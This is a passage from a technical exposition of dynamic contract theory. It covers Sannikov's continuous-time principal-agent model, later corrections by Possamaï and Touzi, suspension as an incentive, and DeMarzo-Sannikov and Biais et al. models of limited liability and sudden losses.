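The manager earns nothing until W reaches about 0.13. Where F′ is positive, paying him would cost the owner money and push W down towards the point where she loses him. Withholding pay makes W grow as fast as possible. Sannikov calls this range probationary. In general it extends to the point where F′ = −1/u′(0). With square-root utility, u′(0) is infinite, so 1/u′(0) is zero and the range ends where profit peaks.

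As W rises in the example, effort falls, rises slightly, and then falls again. The best sensitivity is 1 divided by the sum of the two cost columns, and effort is that sensitivity minus 0.4. As W increases, the cost of promised utility rises and the cost of risk falls. Between 0 and 0.08 the cost of promised utility rises by more than the cost of risk falls, so effort drops. From 0.08 to 0.14 the cost of risk falls faster, and effort recovers a little. After that, the income effect dominates. I wouldn't put much weight on the small rise, but the two costs move in opposite directions in other examples too, so there is no general reason for effort to move one way with W.

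Under different preferences, effort can rise with W. In the limited-liability model with a deadline, the manager has exponential utility, so his wealth doesn't affect the cost of compensating him for work. W then affects effort only through the risk of reaching zero, which shrinks as W grows. The best sensitivity, which equals effort in that model, is therefore increasing and concave in W at any date before the deadline. It also rises as the deadline approaches, because less time is left for a damaging shock. At the deadline, for every positive W, it reaches the constant level in Holmström and Milgrom's linear contract.

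### How pay and promises drift

Differentiating the HJB equation shows which way W moves on average. Because c and a are already optimal, small changes in them have no first-order effect (the envelope theorem), and what is left, as Sannikov shows, is

$$\big(W-u(c)+h(a)\big)F''(W)+\tfrac12r\sigma^2\gamma(a)^2F'''(W)=0 .$$

F″ is negative, so the drift of W has the same sign as F‴. If F‴ is positive, F″ gets closer to zero as W rises, and exposing the manager to risk costs the owner less. The owner therefore times pay so that W drifts in whichever direction makes incentives cheaper.

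In the example, W drifts up throughout, by about 0.056 a year at W = 0.14 but by almost nothing between 0.6 and 0.8. Sannikov simulated a population of identical managers who all start at the highest W at which the owner doesn't lose money. More of them retire at the top of the range than at zero, although they start in the lower part. Over time, their incomes become more unequal and their average effort falls.

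By Itô's lemma, the drift of F′(W) is r times the left-hand side of the equation above, which is zero. While pay is positive, F′(W) = −1/u′(c), so 1/u′(c), the owner's cost of giving the manager one more unit of utility through pay, is a martingale. This is the inverse Euler equation, the continuous-time counterpart of Rogerson's two-period condition.

With u = √c, the cost is 2√c, so the manager's utility from pay has no drift. Pay is the square of this utility, and the average of a square exceeds the square of the average, so average pay must rise until he retires. For example, if √c is 0.5 today and will be 0.4 or 0.6 with equal chance, pay is 0.25 now and will be 0.26 on average later.

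Sannikov points out that the condition holds for very different wage paths, including all those that arise when the manager can quit, be replaced or win promotion.

### Quitting, replacement and promotion

These possibilities change only the boundaries of the problem, and the same HJB equation applies between them. The owner replaces F₀ with a function that gives her best profit from ending the current arrangement at each W. Sannikov's third theorem shows that a concave solution lying on or above the new function, and meeting it at two points, describes the optimal contract between those points. If no such solution exists for some starting W, she does best by choosing at random among the ways of ending the arrangement at time zero.

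A manager who can leave for a job worth W̃ will quit when his continuation value falls to W̃. The lower boundary moves from zero to W̃, and F(W̃) = 0. If the owner can instead replace him and expects to earn D from his successor, her profit from retiring him rises by D at every W, and the upper boundary is the point where F touches F₀ + D. The lower condition should be F(0) = D, because the owner can also replace a manager whose value has reached zero, but Sannikov's paper prints it as F(0) = 0. If identical managers are plentiful and replacing one costs C, D is the maximum of F minus C.

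Promotion requires the owner to spend K on training. The manager's effort a then produces θa, with θ above 1, and his outside option may improve too. A trained manager needs less sensitivity, γ(a)/θ instead of γ(a), because each unit of effort moves output further. F_p is the owner's profit from a trained manager. Before promotion, her profit F starts at zero and ends where it touches F_p − K. She doesn't train him on his first day because training is expensive and makes it easier for him to leave, and because delaying it lets the prospect of promotion motivate him.

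To compare these arrangements, Sannikov looks at managers who earn the same positive wage, since employers and researchers observe wages more easily than continuation values. Equal wages mean equal F′. Rearranging the HJB equation gives

$$F-WF'=\max_{a>0,\;c\ge0}\Big\{a-c-F'u(c)+F'h(a)+\tfrac12r\sigma^2\gamma(a)^2F''\Big\}.$$

The left-hand side is the height at which the tangent to F at W crosses the vertical axis. If one profit curve lies above another, its tangent also lies above the other curve's tangent of the same slope. Where the slopes are equal, c and F′ on the right-hand side are the same for both curves, so F″ must be closer to zero for the higher one. Exposing the manager to risk therefore costs the owner less on the higher curve, and the owner asks for at least as much effort.

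The higher curve also makes his wage less sensitive to recent results. Sannikov measures the mix of incentives by the volatility of pay relative to that of W. At a given wage, this ratio is proportional to |F″|, which is smaller on a higher profit curve, so short-term incentives such as bonuses and piece rates are weaker and long-term ones are stronger. An outside option lowers the owner's profit curve, at least if W̃ is small enough that hiring him on the original terms would have been profitable, while the options to replace or promote him raise it.

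| Compared with the basic contract | Timing of pay | Effort at the same wage | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager can quit | Later | Lower | More short-term |
| Owner can replace him | Earlier or later | Higher | More long-term |
| Owner can promote him | Later | Higher | More long-term |

The timing column compares managers with the same W, because a steeper profit curve means lower pay at that W. When the manager can quit, paying him less now moves W away from the quitting point. A manager who expects a promotion accepts less now because he expects to gain later. But if other firms value his new skills more, promoting him becomes less profitable for the owner. Sannikov finds that the owner then pays the manager earlier, the manager puts in less effort, and incentives become more short-term.

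Sannikov compares these predictions with Edward Lazear's study of a company that installs car windscreens. Productivity rose by 44% when the company introduced piece rates. Before that, only promotion and the threat of dismissal had motivated the installers. Sannikov suggests that these two incentives mattered little in that job but matter a great deal for junior academics, who rarely earn piece rates. This reading is plausible, but the model wasn't fitted to either case.

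### When both parties are patient

As r falls to zero, the loss from not seeing effort disappears. The benchmark is what economists call the first best, the profit F̄(W) that the owner would earn if she could dictate effort as well as pay. She would then hold both constant, at levels ā and c̄ that satisfy

$$W=u(\bar c)-h(\bar a),\qquad \bar F'(W)=-\frac1{u'(\bar c)}=-\frac1{h'(\bar a)} .$$

Sannikov's fifth theorem says that for small r, and for W strictly between zero and the first-best retirement point,

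$$F(W)=\bar F(W)+\tfrac12r\sigma^2\gamma(\bar a)^2\bar F''(W)+o(r),$$

where o(r) stands for terms that become negligible compared with r. F̄″ is negative, so the second term is the loss from hidden effort, and it shrinks in proportion to r.

The owner can get this close to the first best because a patient manager's rewards and punishments can be spread over a long future. To induce effort a, the contract has to move W by rγ(a), an amount that is small when r is small, for each unit of unexpected output. The variance of W per year is therefore proportional to r², and over the relevant horizon of about 1/r years the total variance is proportional to r. Sannikov shows this with a simple contract in which the owner asks for the first-best effort and pays the first-best wage at the current W. Under this contract W has no drift and moves only with surprises in output.

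In the example, at W = 0.333, if the principal could observe effort, she would pay 0.36 and ask for effort of 0.433, earning about 0.073. The formula gives a loss from hidden effort of 0.32r, or 0.003 at r = 0.01. At r = 0.1, it gives 0.032, but the actual loss is about 0.067, so a discount rate of 10% is evidently too high for the approximation. One reason is that the formula leaves out the chance that W reaches zero and the manager retires, which is not negligible at this rate but whose effect fades very quickly as r falls.

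The contract also becomes simpler in the limit. The upper retirement point moves from 0.96 to 1.25, where the work would not be worth buying even if effort could be guaranteed at no cost. W stops drifting, so pay is neither front-loaded nor back-loaded. Effort depends only on the income effect and falls steadily as W rises. Economists working in discrete time had often studied patient agents because that case is easier to solve, but Sannikov argues that it removes the timing of pay and the changes in the cost of risk over a career, which are most of what makes long contracts interesting.

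## When the agent is retired, suspended or never retired

Under Sannikov's contract, the manager leaves with nothing if W falls to zero and retires with pay if it reaches W_gp. Sannikov argued that a sufficiently well-off manager is always retired with pay because of the income effect. Producing a unit of output causes him at least some fixed amount of disutility, and compensating him for it takes ever more money as his pay rises. Possamaï and Touzi disputed this in a 2020 preprint, published in 2025, concluding that a golden parachute exists only in certain circumstances. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, and we can work out most of it by hand.

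### Buying one more instant of work

Suppose the owner is about to retire the manager at W, on constant pay c with u(c) = W. She could instead keep him working for a short time dt on the same pay and retire him afterwards. By Itô's lemma, this changes her profit by r dt times

$$a+F_0'(W)\,h(a)+\tfrac12r\sigma^2\gamma(a)^2F_0''(W).$$

As in the HJB equation, this sum is output less the costs of effort and risk. J(W) denotes the largest value it can take with positive effort. If J(W) is positive, retiring the agent at W is a mistake.

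In Sannikov's example (u = √c, h = 0.5a² + 0.4a, r = 0.1, σ = 1), F₀ = −W² and the sum is

$$a(0.92-0.8W)-(W+0.1)a^2-0.016 .$$

When W is below about 0.84, some level of effort makes it profitable for the owner to have the manager work another instant before she retires him. Between 0.84 and 0.96, that extra instant would lose her money, but she waits until 0.96 to retire him because retirement is permanent and a little bad luck would lower W to where his work is profitable again.

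The owner won't postpone the agent's retirement forever if the marginal cost of effort at zero, β = h′(0), is positive. Possamaï and Touzi prove this by comparison with the first best, where the owner can see effort. Hidden effort can't raise her profit, and even in the first best she would stop buying effort once F₀′ fell to −1/β. In the example, that happens at W = 1.25, so W_gp can't be higher. This proof makes Sannikov's income-effect argument rigorous.

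The bound can be very large when β is small. In the first version of their paper, Possamaï and Touzi plotted a case with β = 0.01 and F₀ = −W^1.5, and took the plot as strong evidence that the owner never retires the manager. By the comparison just described, she must retire him before W reaches about 4,450. J is still positive at 3,600, so a plot would have to extend at least that far to show the retirement point. The revised version omits the plot.

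### Managers who never retire, and managers nobody hires

Now let the first bit of effort cost nothing. With h = 0.5a² and the rest of the example unchanged, γ(a) = a and the sum becomes

$$a-(W+r)\,a^2 .$$

This is positive for small a, however large W is. Output grows in proportion to effort, while both costs grow with its square, so the owner always gains by asking for a little effort. At W = 10 the manager earns 100 a year, and the owner still gains about 0.025 a year by asking for effort of 0.05. She never retires him with pay, though a run of bad luck can still take W to zero.

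The argument works only if the manager can choose small efforts. If he can only idle or work at 0.5, working lowers his utility by 0.125, and compensating him costs the owner 0.25W. Above W = 2, this exceeds the value of the output, and the golden parachute returns. Because the required sensitivity is h′(a), h′(a)² must also be small compared with a when a is small. Possamaï and Touzi's proof takes this for granted, but the condition fails for an effort cost such as a^1.25.

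This is consistent with Sannikov's theorem, which assumes that h(a) is at least some positive constant times a, but it shows how much the theorem depends on that assumption. Whether a rich manager ever stops working depends on how unpleasant his first few minutes of work are, which seems hard to measure accurately.

The golden parachute can also fail to exist because the manager never gets the job. Let the cost of effort be ½ka² + βa, and write η for ½rσ², as Possamaï and Touzi do. The condition for a profitable contract, a > r(a + 0.4)² in the example, is that J(0) is positive. With this cost of effort and the same F₀, it requires some effort to satisfy

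$$a>2\eta\,(ka+\beta)^2 .$$

The ratio a/(ka + β)² is largest at a = β/k, where it equals 1/(4kβ). A suitable effort therefore exists exactly when

$$8\beta\eta k<1 .$$

In Sannikov's example β = 0.4, η = 0.05 and k = 1, so the left-hand side is 0.16 and hiring is worthwhile. The left-hand side reaches 1 if r rises to 0.625, the limit found earlier, or if σ or β rises to 2.5 instead. At and beyond that point, J is zero or negative at every W. The best contract for a manager who requires W then pays him to do nothing, so an owner who is free to hire nobody will not hire him.

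This case falls within Sannikov's assumptions, but he notes in a footnote that if r is large enough, W_gp is zero and no contract earns a positive profit. With equal discount rates, his claim therefore holds for any manager worth hiring, provided the equation has the solution he says it has.

The two versions of Possamaï and Touzi's paper differ on this condition. In 2020 the main proposition listed J(0) > 0 as a case without a golden parachute, while the worked example gave 8βηk ≥ 1, which means J(0) ≤ 0. The proposition would have ruled out a golden parachute in Sannikov's own example, although the same draft plotted one. The derivation above and the 2022 revision both agree with the worked example. The revision still has two related slips, neither of which affects the theorems. One remark says that a manager never retires when β is large, but in that case the manager is never hired. The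 numerical section also gives k as 0.5 for Sannikov's example, which would make the product 0.08.

### What the original proof left out

Sannikov's HJB equation allows only positive effort. The owner's actual problem also lets her ask for none, and the full equation is

$$F=WF'+\max_{c\ge0}\{-c-F'u(c)\}+\max\Big\{0,\ \max_{a>0}\big[a+F'h(a)+\tfrac12r\sigma^2\gamma(a)^2F''\big]\Big\}.$$

The zero in the last term represents the option of no effort. Without it, the equation doesn't determine when the owner should stop, so Sannikov has to add the retirement point as a boundary condition and then show that a suitable curve exists.

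If we continue Sannikov's curve past W_gp, it lies above F₀, the owner's true profit there. In 2020 Possamaï and Touzi presented this as evidence that his equation is not equivalent to the full one. They are right that the two are not equivalent, but the gap doesn't contradict his theorem, which claims only that the curve is an upper bound on profit beyond W_gp.

Possamaï and Touzi's more serious objection concerns the shooting argument. Sannikov first caps pay at the level where u′(c) equals the lower bound on the cost of effort, and keeps the sensitivity away from zero, so that the equation is well behaved. They call his proof that a suitable starting slope exists "not rigorous", though they don't identify a particular step as false.

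They avoid shooting by treating the owner's problem as a combined control and stopping problem, in which she chooses pay, sensitivity and a retirement date. A general theorem by Lin, Ren, Touzi and Yang on contracts that end at a random date lets them use W as the state variable. They then define F as the best profit the owner can get and prove that it solves the full equation.

At this stage nobody knows whether F has a first derivative, let alone a second. The usual remedy is a viscosity solution, which replaces the missing derivatives with those of smooth curves that touch F. If a smooth curve touches F from below at W, F(W) must be at least as large as the right-hand side of the equation calculated with that curve's derivatives. If the curve touches from above, F(W) must be no larger. The first condition means that no choice of pay and effort yields more than F, and the second that F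 is no more than some choice can yield. Where F is smooth, the two conditions together reduce to the ordinary equation.

Choi had already taken this route in a 2014 thesis, replacing F₀ with a general continuous retirement profit that stays below the first best. Choi proves that the owner's best profit is concave, continuous and the only viscosity solution. According to Possamaï and Touzi, Choi doesn't prove that an optimal contract exists, and assumes that retiring the manager temporarily is never optimal.

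To fill that gap, they assume that F₀′ is concave. For u = c^(1/γ), where γ is a number rather than the function γ(a), this means γ ≥ 2, and Sannikov's square root is the case γ = 2. As W rises, F₀′ and F₀″ then both fall or stay the same, so J can't rise. If the manager's work stops being worth buying at some W, it stays that way at every higher W, and the owner retires him at zero and at every W from W_gp upwards, but nowhere in between.

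Without the assumption, J can change sign twice. With u = c^(2/3) and the other values from the example, J is negative when W is below about 0.004, positive over a middle range, and negative again at the top. It is negative in the lowest range because F₀ curves so sharply there that risk is very expensive for the owner. She may still not retire anyone in that range, since she may prefer to wait for W to reach the middle one. But the simple argument no longer rules out retirement there, and Possamaï and Touzi could not rule out infinitely many points of contact between F and F₀.

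Between zero and W_gp, the manager works, the noise in W stays away from zero, and the equation determines a smooth F″. Smoothness can fail only at W_gp. In the example, F″ jumps there, from about −1.1 just below W_gp to F₀″ = −2. The 2020 version claimed that the second derivative was continuous everywhere, and the revision allows a jump at this one point. The jump is consistent with Strulovici and Szydlowski's distinction between smooth pasting and super contact. Their theorem on the existence of an optimal contract relied on Sannikov's smooth solution, so it also depended on this step.

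Sannikov's known response to Possamaï and Touzi is friendly and brief. They thank him for comments on their first version and credit him with observing that the problem could include from the start the owner's best way of paying a retired manager. Possamaï and Rossato (2025), in *Golden parachutes under the threat of accidents*, extend the model to a manager who can also make accidents less likely.

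### Why a rest does not pay in the benchmark

The owner could also let the manager rest for a while and then put him back to work. Sannikov says that this is suboptimal, and a geometric argument shows why. Resting him on pay c for an instant helps only if

$$F(W)-WF'(W)<\max_{c\ge0}\{-c-F'(W)u(c)\}.$$

The left-hand side is the vertical intercept of the tangent to F at W, and the right-hand side is the vertical intercept of the line with the same slope that touches F₀ from above. In the benchmark, F is concave and lies on or above F₀ from W = 0 onward. Its tangent therefore also lies on or above F₀, so the inequality can't hold. The zero-effort option can safely be left out of the HJB equation while the manager is working.

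The argument relies on equal discount rates and on F extending down to W = 0. If either condition fails, a rest can be worthwhile.

### When one party is more patient

Let the manager discount at r and the owner at ρ, with her payoff scaled by ρ. A constant pension is then no longer the cheapest way to retire him. If she is the more patient one, she should pay him early, when money matters most to him. If she is less patient, she should pay him late. Possamaï and Touzi replace F₀ with the profit from the best possible pension, which they call the face-lifted reward. With u = √c and ρ below 2r, it is

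$$\bar F_0(W)=-\Big[1-\Big(1-\frac{\rho}{r}\Big)^2\Big]W^2 .$$

The best pension starts by giving the manager utility of (2 − ρ/r)W a year, and this flow then changes at the rate ρ − r. With r = 0.1, the pensions look like this:

| Owner's discount rate ρ | Initial pay | Growth of pay per year | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.25W² | −10% | 0.75W² |
| 0.10 | W² | 0 | W² |
| 0.15 | 0.25W² | +10% | 0.75W² |
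| 0.20 or more | No best pension | – | As close to zero as she likes |

The last row is the degenerate case. An unpaid promise of utility grows at rate r. With square-root utility, the pay needed to honor it grows at rate 2r, but the owner discounts that pay at rate ρ. If ρ is above 2r, delaying payment longer makes the promise cheaper. With ρ = 0.25, a promise of 1 deferred for 100 years becomes a perpetual pension of about 485 million a year, which costs the owner 0.007 today. For u = c^(1/γ), the threshold is ρ = γr.

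She can exploit this even though she can't see effort. She offers the manager a huge W, pays him little or nothing for a very long time, and keeps Y high enough to induce the greatest feasible effort. The noise might take W to zero before the big payment is due, but a high starting W makes that unlikely. In the example with a maximum effort of 1, the chance is at most one in ten thousand for a manager who starts at W = 1, and it falls exponentially as the starting value rises. Her profit approaches the greatest feasible output, as if labour were free. No contract attains this limit, because a manager who is never paid has no reason to work, so an optimal contract doesn't exist. This mostly shows that unlimited commitment is a bad assumption when the owner is very impatient, since no firm could credibly promise such sums.

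When the owner is moderately less patient than the manager, with ρ between r and γr, the main results carry over with F̄₀ in place of F₀. If β is positive and the cost of effort meets further smoothness conditions, the retirement point is finite, though it may again be zero.

Sannikov suggested that the contract might include temporary breaks from effort when the manager is less patient than the owner. Possamaï and Touzi reject this possibility when F₀′ is concave. They also claim that the owner's profit never rises with W in this case, so she would never offer the manager more than he requires.

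That second claim can't be right as it stands. In Sannikov's example, the contract that starts at W = 0.13 earns a profit of about 0.125 when ρ = r = 0.1, and lowering ρ very slightly barely changes this. Profit is zero at W = 0, so it must rise somewhere between W = 0 and W = 0.13.

A manager with a very small W shows what goes wrong. The owner can ask him for nothing and pay him nothing until W has grown to 0.13, and then start the contract. This gives her

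$$\Big(\frac{W}{0.13}\Big)^{\rho/r}F(0.13).$$

As W shrinks, this amount falls more slowly than W does, so the slope of F at zero is infinite. Possamaï and Touzi state in a theorem that the slope is zero. A finite slope could not be positive here, but they don't allow for an infinite one. The same calculation supports Sannikov's suggestion. When W is very close to zero, the noise needed to induce any effort would soon wipe out what the manager has left, so the owner does better to let W recover first.

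### Suspending the manager instead of losing him

When the manager can quit for a job worth W̃, Sannikov assumes that the relationship ends once W falls to W̃. Grochulski and Zhang (2023), in *Termination as an incentive device*, show that the owner can often do better by suspending him. During a suspension he does no work and receives no pay, so what she owes him, W, grows at rate r. This raises W above W̃, so he again has something to lose.

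Let R be the owner's profit if he leaves, and let F be her profit function when reaching W̃ ends the relationship, so that F(W̃) = R. If she suspends him for a short time Δ instead, W grows to about W̃(1 + rΔ), and she has to wait Δ for her profit. Her gain is approximately

$$r\Delta\,\big(\tilde W F'(\tilde W)-R\big).$$

So suspension is better when F′(W̃) is above R/W̃, which means that the tangent to F at W̃ crosses the vertical axis below zero. This is impossible in the benchmark but possible here because F starts at W̃.

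In Sannikov's example of quitting, W̃ = 0.1 and R = 0. Profit rises from zero at W̃, so the condition holds and the contract he calls optimal is not optimal. With R = 0, suspension beats termination in every profitable relationship with a positive W̃. He couldn't see this from his equation because it leaves out zero effort. The better contract still earns less than the benchmark, where the manager can't leave, so his conclusion that the threat of quitting lowers effort at a given wage still holds.

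To find the optimal contract, Grochulski and Zhang raise the profit curve at W̃ until its tangent there passes through the origin. The owner then gains nothing more by lengthening the suspension. Each time W reaches W̃, it moves up immediately, but it returns so often that the total time it spends there is positive. The manager never leaves after poor results and stays until W rises high enough for him to retire.

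A higher R makes suspension less attractive, because the owner has to wait for it. Suspension is most useful at moderate values of W̃. At W̃ = 0, an unpaid manager's promised value W never grows, so suspension would last forever, which is why Sannikov's benchmark doesn't include it. At a small W̃, suspension takes a long time. With r = 0.1 and W̃ = 0.1, two years without pay raise W only to about 0.122. At a high W̃, suspension is quick, but the owner has little profit left to protect. A manager with a better outside option can therefore stay longer than one with a worse option.

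The result also depends on what a suspended manager does. Grochulski and Zhang assume that he produces nothing, gets zero utility and needs no incentives. Suspension works only if it is worse for him than his outside option, since otherwise W wouldn't rise. Giving him tedious work that the owner can easily check would make suspension more effective, because it would lower his current utility and shorten the suspension. The owner might not need to cut his pay. Their example is a professor who gets a heavy teaching load after a poor period of research.

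When the principal and the agent have equal discount rates, the principal should wait until W reaches W̃ before suspending the agent. In a 2013 model by John Zhu, the principal is more patient than the agent and may suspend him before he reaches the point of quitting, because she cares less about the immediate loss of output.

The best contract also depends on whether the two parties can commit not to renegotiate. If they can renegotiate, Grochulski and Zhang find that the best contract has a lower limit, which the contract itself determines. At that limit, it dismisses the agent at random if R is positive and suspends the agent if R is zero.

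They predict suspensions in mid-level jobs, where replacing a worker is costly and his outside options are moderate, and dismissals in low-level and top jobs. In the model, a small change in either party's outside option can switch the contract from one to the other and greatly change how long the job lasts. Job durations could therefore help test the prediction, but comparing them alone wouldn't rule out explanations the model omits, such as an employer learning that a worker is bad at the job.

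## Risk-neutral agents, limited liability and sudden losses

If the manager were risk-neutral and rich enough, the owner could sell him the firm, and he would have no reason to slack because he would bear every gain and loss. A manager without money can't buy the firm or cover its losses, so the owner needs a contract that works with limited punishments. DeMarzo and Sannikov (2006) solved this problem in *Optimal Security Design and Dynamic Capital Structure in a Continuous-Time Agency Model* and showed how to implement the solution with debt, shares and a credit line.

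### A manager who can take the cash

The firm's cash flow is dX = μ dt + σ dB. The manager sees X, but the owner sees only the cash he reports, X̂. The manager keeps a fraction λ of each dollar he hides, and the rest is spent on concealing it. The owner covers the firm's losses until she closes it. She then gets L from liquidation, and the manager takes an outside option worth R.

The manager discounts at r and the owner at a lower rate ρ. Payoffs are now discounted totals in money, without the factor r used earlier. If C is the total the manager has received so far, the martingale argument gives

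$$dW=rW\,dt-dC+Y\,(d\hat X-\mu\,dt).$$

If the manager hides a dollar, he gains λ and his continuation value falls by Y. He therefore reports truthfully if and only if Y ≥ λ at almost every moment.

A manager who shirks can pose the same problem as one who steals. Suppose the owner sees the cash flow, but shirking reduces it by A a year and is worth λA a year to the manager. The manager works only if Y ≥ λ, so the best contract that always induces work is the same as the one that prevents theft.

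Secret saving would distort incentives in Sannikov's model but does not do so here. A risk-neutral manager values a dollar the same whether he is rich or poor, and his savings earn less than r, so he has no reason to save.

### When to pay and when to close

Between payments, the owner's profit must satisfy

$$\rho F(W)=\max_{Y\ge\lambda}\Big\{\mu+rWF'(W)+\tfrac12\sigma^2Y^2F''(W)\Big\}.$$

F is concave even though neither party dislikes risk, because noise can bring W down to the point where the firm closes. The owner therefore sets Y = λ, and the equation becomes linear:

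$$\rho F=\mu+rWF'+\tfrac12\lambda^2\sigma^2F'' .$$

The lower boundary condition is F(R) = L. Preventing theft requires Y to be at least λ, but once W has fallen to R, noise would then push W below R, which is what the manager can get elsewhere. The owner therefore has to close the firm, even though it is profitable and the manager took nothing.

She can always reduce what she owes the manager by paying cash, so F′ can't be below −1. Where F′ is above −1, promising the manager another dollar costs her less than a dollar, so she prefers promising to paying. Let W̄ be the lowest W at which F′ = −1. If W starts above W̄, she pays the manager the difference in cash at once.

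The threshold must also satisfy F″(W̄) = 0. If F″ were positive there, F′ would be below −1 just to the left, and she should have paid earlier. If it were negative, she could earn more than her required return by letting W rise a little further before paying. This is the super contact condition, which was unnecessary at Sannikov's retirement point because retirement is permanent. Substituting both conditions into the equation gives

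$$\rho F(\bar W)+r\bar W=\mu .$$

At the threshold W̄, the returns that the owner and manager require add up to the whole expected cash flow. Delaying a dollar of pay costs r − ρ a year because the manager is more impatient than the owner, but it also keeps the promise to the manager larger and the firm further from closure. Below W̄, this extra safety is worth more than the delay costs. If r and ρ were equal, delay would cost nothing, the owner would always want to postpone payment further, and no optimal contract would exist.

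W̄ is a reflecting boundary. When coin tosses move W in discrete steps, the owner pays the manager any amount by which a step would take W above W̄. In the continuous-time limit, she pays only when W equals W̄. W spends zero total time at W̄, but the payments still add up to a positive amount, so the manager's pay can't be expressed as a yearly rate.

### A firm worth 100

DeMarzo and Sannikov plot the case μ = 10, σ = 5, L = 25, R = 0, λ = 1, ρ = 10% and r = 15%. Solving the equation numerically gives W̄ ≈ 26.4. The last column shows how much of its credit line the firm has drawn under the financing arrangement described below.

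| W | Owner's profit F | F′ | Credit drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 7.25 | 26.4 |
| 5 | 53.4 | 4.10 | 21.4 |
| 10 | 66.8 | 1.41 | 16.4 |
| 14.2 | 69.5 | 0 | 12.2 |
| 20 | 66.5 | −0.84 | 6.4 |
| 26.4 | 60.4 | −1 | 0 |

If nobody could steal, the firm would be worth 10/0.1 = 100. At the threshold, the owner's and the manager's claims add up to 86.8. The difference of 13.2 is the cost of delaying an impatient manager's pay and of eventually closing the firm. Closure is certain because payments stop W from rising above 26.4 and a long enough run of losses will take it to zero.

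Near closure, another dollar promised to the manager raises the owner's profit by about 7. When W reaches zero, both would therefore prefer a new contract starting at W = 14.2, which would give the owner 69.5 instead of 25. But if the manager expected a rescue, the threat of closure would no longer work as an incentive. DeMarzo and Sannikov show that when the parties can renegotiate, investors can break even only on a project that costs no more than L to start. This firm therefore couldn't raise 30, even though its investors could earn up to 69.5 if they could commit not to renegotiate.

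The example also shows a limit to the equivalence with hidden effort. The owner may prefer to let the manager shirk after some histories, since W then doesn't have to respond to noise. DeMarzo and Sannikov rule this out when A is large enough, but no finite A is large enough when λ = 1. Shirking then costs the firm exactly what the manager gains from it, so just below W̄, where a promise is almost as expensive as cash, the owner can reward him by letting him shirk and keep noise out of W at almost no cost.

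### Debt, shares and a credit line

In the example, the manager can hold all the shares in a firm with long-term debt of 60.4 at 10% interest and a credit line of 26.4 at 15%. The firm draws on the line to cover losses and repays it out of profits. The manager decides when to pay dividends. If the firm exceeds its credit limit or misses an interest payment, the lenders close it. When the firm has drawn M, the manager's continuation value is W = 26.4 − M, so the credit balance is the only record of the past that the contract needs.

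The manager could draw all the remaining credit, pay it to himself as a dividend and default. He would get 26.4 − M, the same amount he expects from running the firm properly. Interest on the debt is 6.04 a year and interest on a fully drawn line would be 3.96, which together equal the expected cash flow of 10. With more debt, he would draw the whole line at once, and with less, he would hoard cash after repaying the line. With this amount of debt, he pays dividends as soon as he has repaid the line, because cash left in the firm earns only 10%.

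For other values of λ, he holds a fraction λ of the shares and outside investors hold the rest. The credit limit is (W̄ − R)/λ, and the debt D satisfies

$$\rho D=\mu-\frac{rR}{\lambda}-r\,\frac{\bar W-R}{\lambda}.$$

Who has the bargaining power affects only the contract's starting point. If investors compete to fund a project costing 30, they give the manager about 30.4 in cash at the start and an undrawn credit line. If investors set the terms, they start the manager at a continuation value of W = 14.2, so the firm begins with 12.2 of its credit already drawn.

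Riskier firms need larger credit lines, and the interest on these leaves less cash to service long-term debt. At σ = 12.5, DeMarzo and Sannikov find that this debt falls below the firm's liquidation value. At σ = 19.07 it is negative, so the firm must keep a deposit with its lender, and the interest on the deposit helps pay for the credit line. This may explain why some firms borrow at high rates while holding cash at low ones. In *Dynamic Security Design*, Biais, Mariotti and colleagues (2004) use the firm's cash reserves instead of a credit line to track past performance. Their model is in discrete time, and they also study its continuous-time limit.

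The arrangement is fragile if investors overestimate the manager's patience. Suppose they know only that his discount rate r is between 10% and 11%. If they design the contract for 11%, they lose at most about 2.5% of what they could have earned. If they design it for a rate below his true one, he empties the credit line immediately and they lose about 90%.

### Rare, large losses

Brownian noise is a good model of daily cash flow but not of sudden large losses, such as a refinery explosion. *Large Risks, Limited Liability, and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2010) studies a manager whose effort makes such losses less frequent. The firm earns a steady μ a year, and each loss costs the owner ℓ. Losses arrive at random, at an average rate of q a year if the manager takes care and q + Δ if he doesn't. Carelessness saves him effort worth g a year. Both parties are again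 risk-neutral, the manager has limited liability, and r is above ρ.

The only news is whether a loss has occurred. If each loss lowers W by H, carelessness gains the manager g a year and costs him ΔH, so he takes care exactly when

$$H\ \ge\ b=\frac g\Delta .$$

The owner chooses the smallest drop, b. For W to remain a correct forecast, it must rise a little faster between losses, at the rate rW + qb. Her profit from a full-sized firm therefore satisfies

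$$\rho F(W)=\mu-q\ell+(rW+qb)F'(W)-q\big[F(W)-F(W-b)\big].$$

The equation for F has no second derivative, because W moves smoothly except when it jumps. It instead contains F(W − b), the owner's profit after a loss. This makes it a delay differential equation, since the slope of F at W depends on the value of F at W − b.

W must always be at least b, or the manager would have too little left to lose in the next loss. If a loss would take W below b, the owner shrinks the firm. Biais and colleagues assume that earnings, losses and the benefit of carelessness are all proportional to size, so a firm of half the size needs a drop of only b/2. When W is between b and 2b, a loss leaves W − b, and the owner keeps a fraction

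$$\frac{W-b}{b}$$

of the firm. The manager's continuation value per unit of remaining size is then exactly b. It follows that F is a straight line from zero up to b, where it has a kink.

The *Supplement to "Large Risks, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard"* (2009) solves the equation one interval at a time. Once we guess the slope of the straight part, we know F(W − b) for every W between b and 2b, so the equation there is an ordinary differential equation. Its solution gives the delayed term between 2b and 3b, and so on. The right slope is the largest for which F′ still reaches −1, much as in Sannikov's shooting method.

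Suppose a firm earns 12 a year and suffers a loss of 20 about once every ten years if the manager takes care, or twice as often if he doesn't. Carelessness is worth 0.5 a year to him, so b = 0.5/0.1 = 5. With the same discount rates as before and no investment, the payout threshold is about 14.9. At the threshold, the owner pays the manager rW̄ + qb, or about 2.7 a year, which keeps W constant. This is an ordinary wage, unlike the payments at the threshold in the Brownian model.

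A loss cuts W to 9.9 and stops his pay for about two years if no other loss follows. A second loss straight after the first would cut W to 4.9, and the owner would shrink the firm by about 2%. If no loss occurred in the next year, W would recover from 5 to about 6.35 per unit of size. A third loss would then cut it to 1.35, and the owner would cut the firm to 27% of its size.

The owner could instead close the whole firm with probability 73%, which would give her the same expected profit. Either way, the cut comes without warning, whereas in the Brownian model W moves continuously, so everyone can see it approach R. With sudden losses, the owner never needs to close the firm outright, though without investment its size shrinks towards zero in the long run. This is the best contract that always induces care, but letting the manager be careless for a while may sometimes be better.

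### What accidents do to retirement

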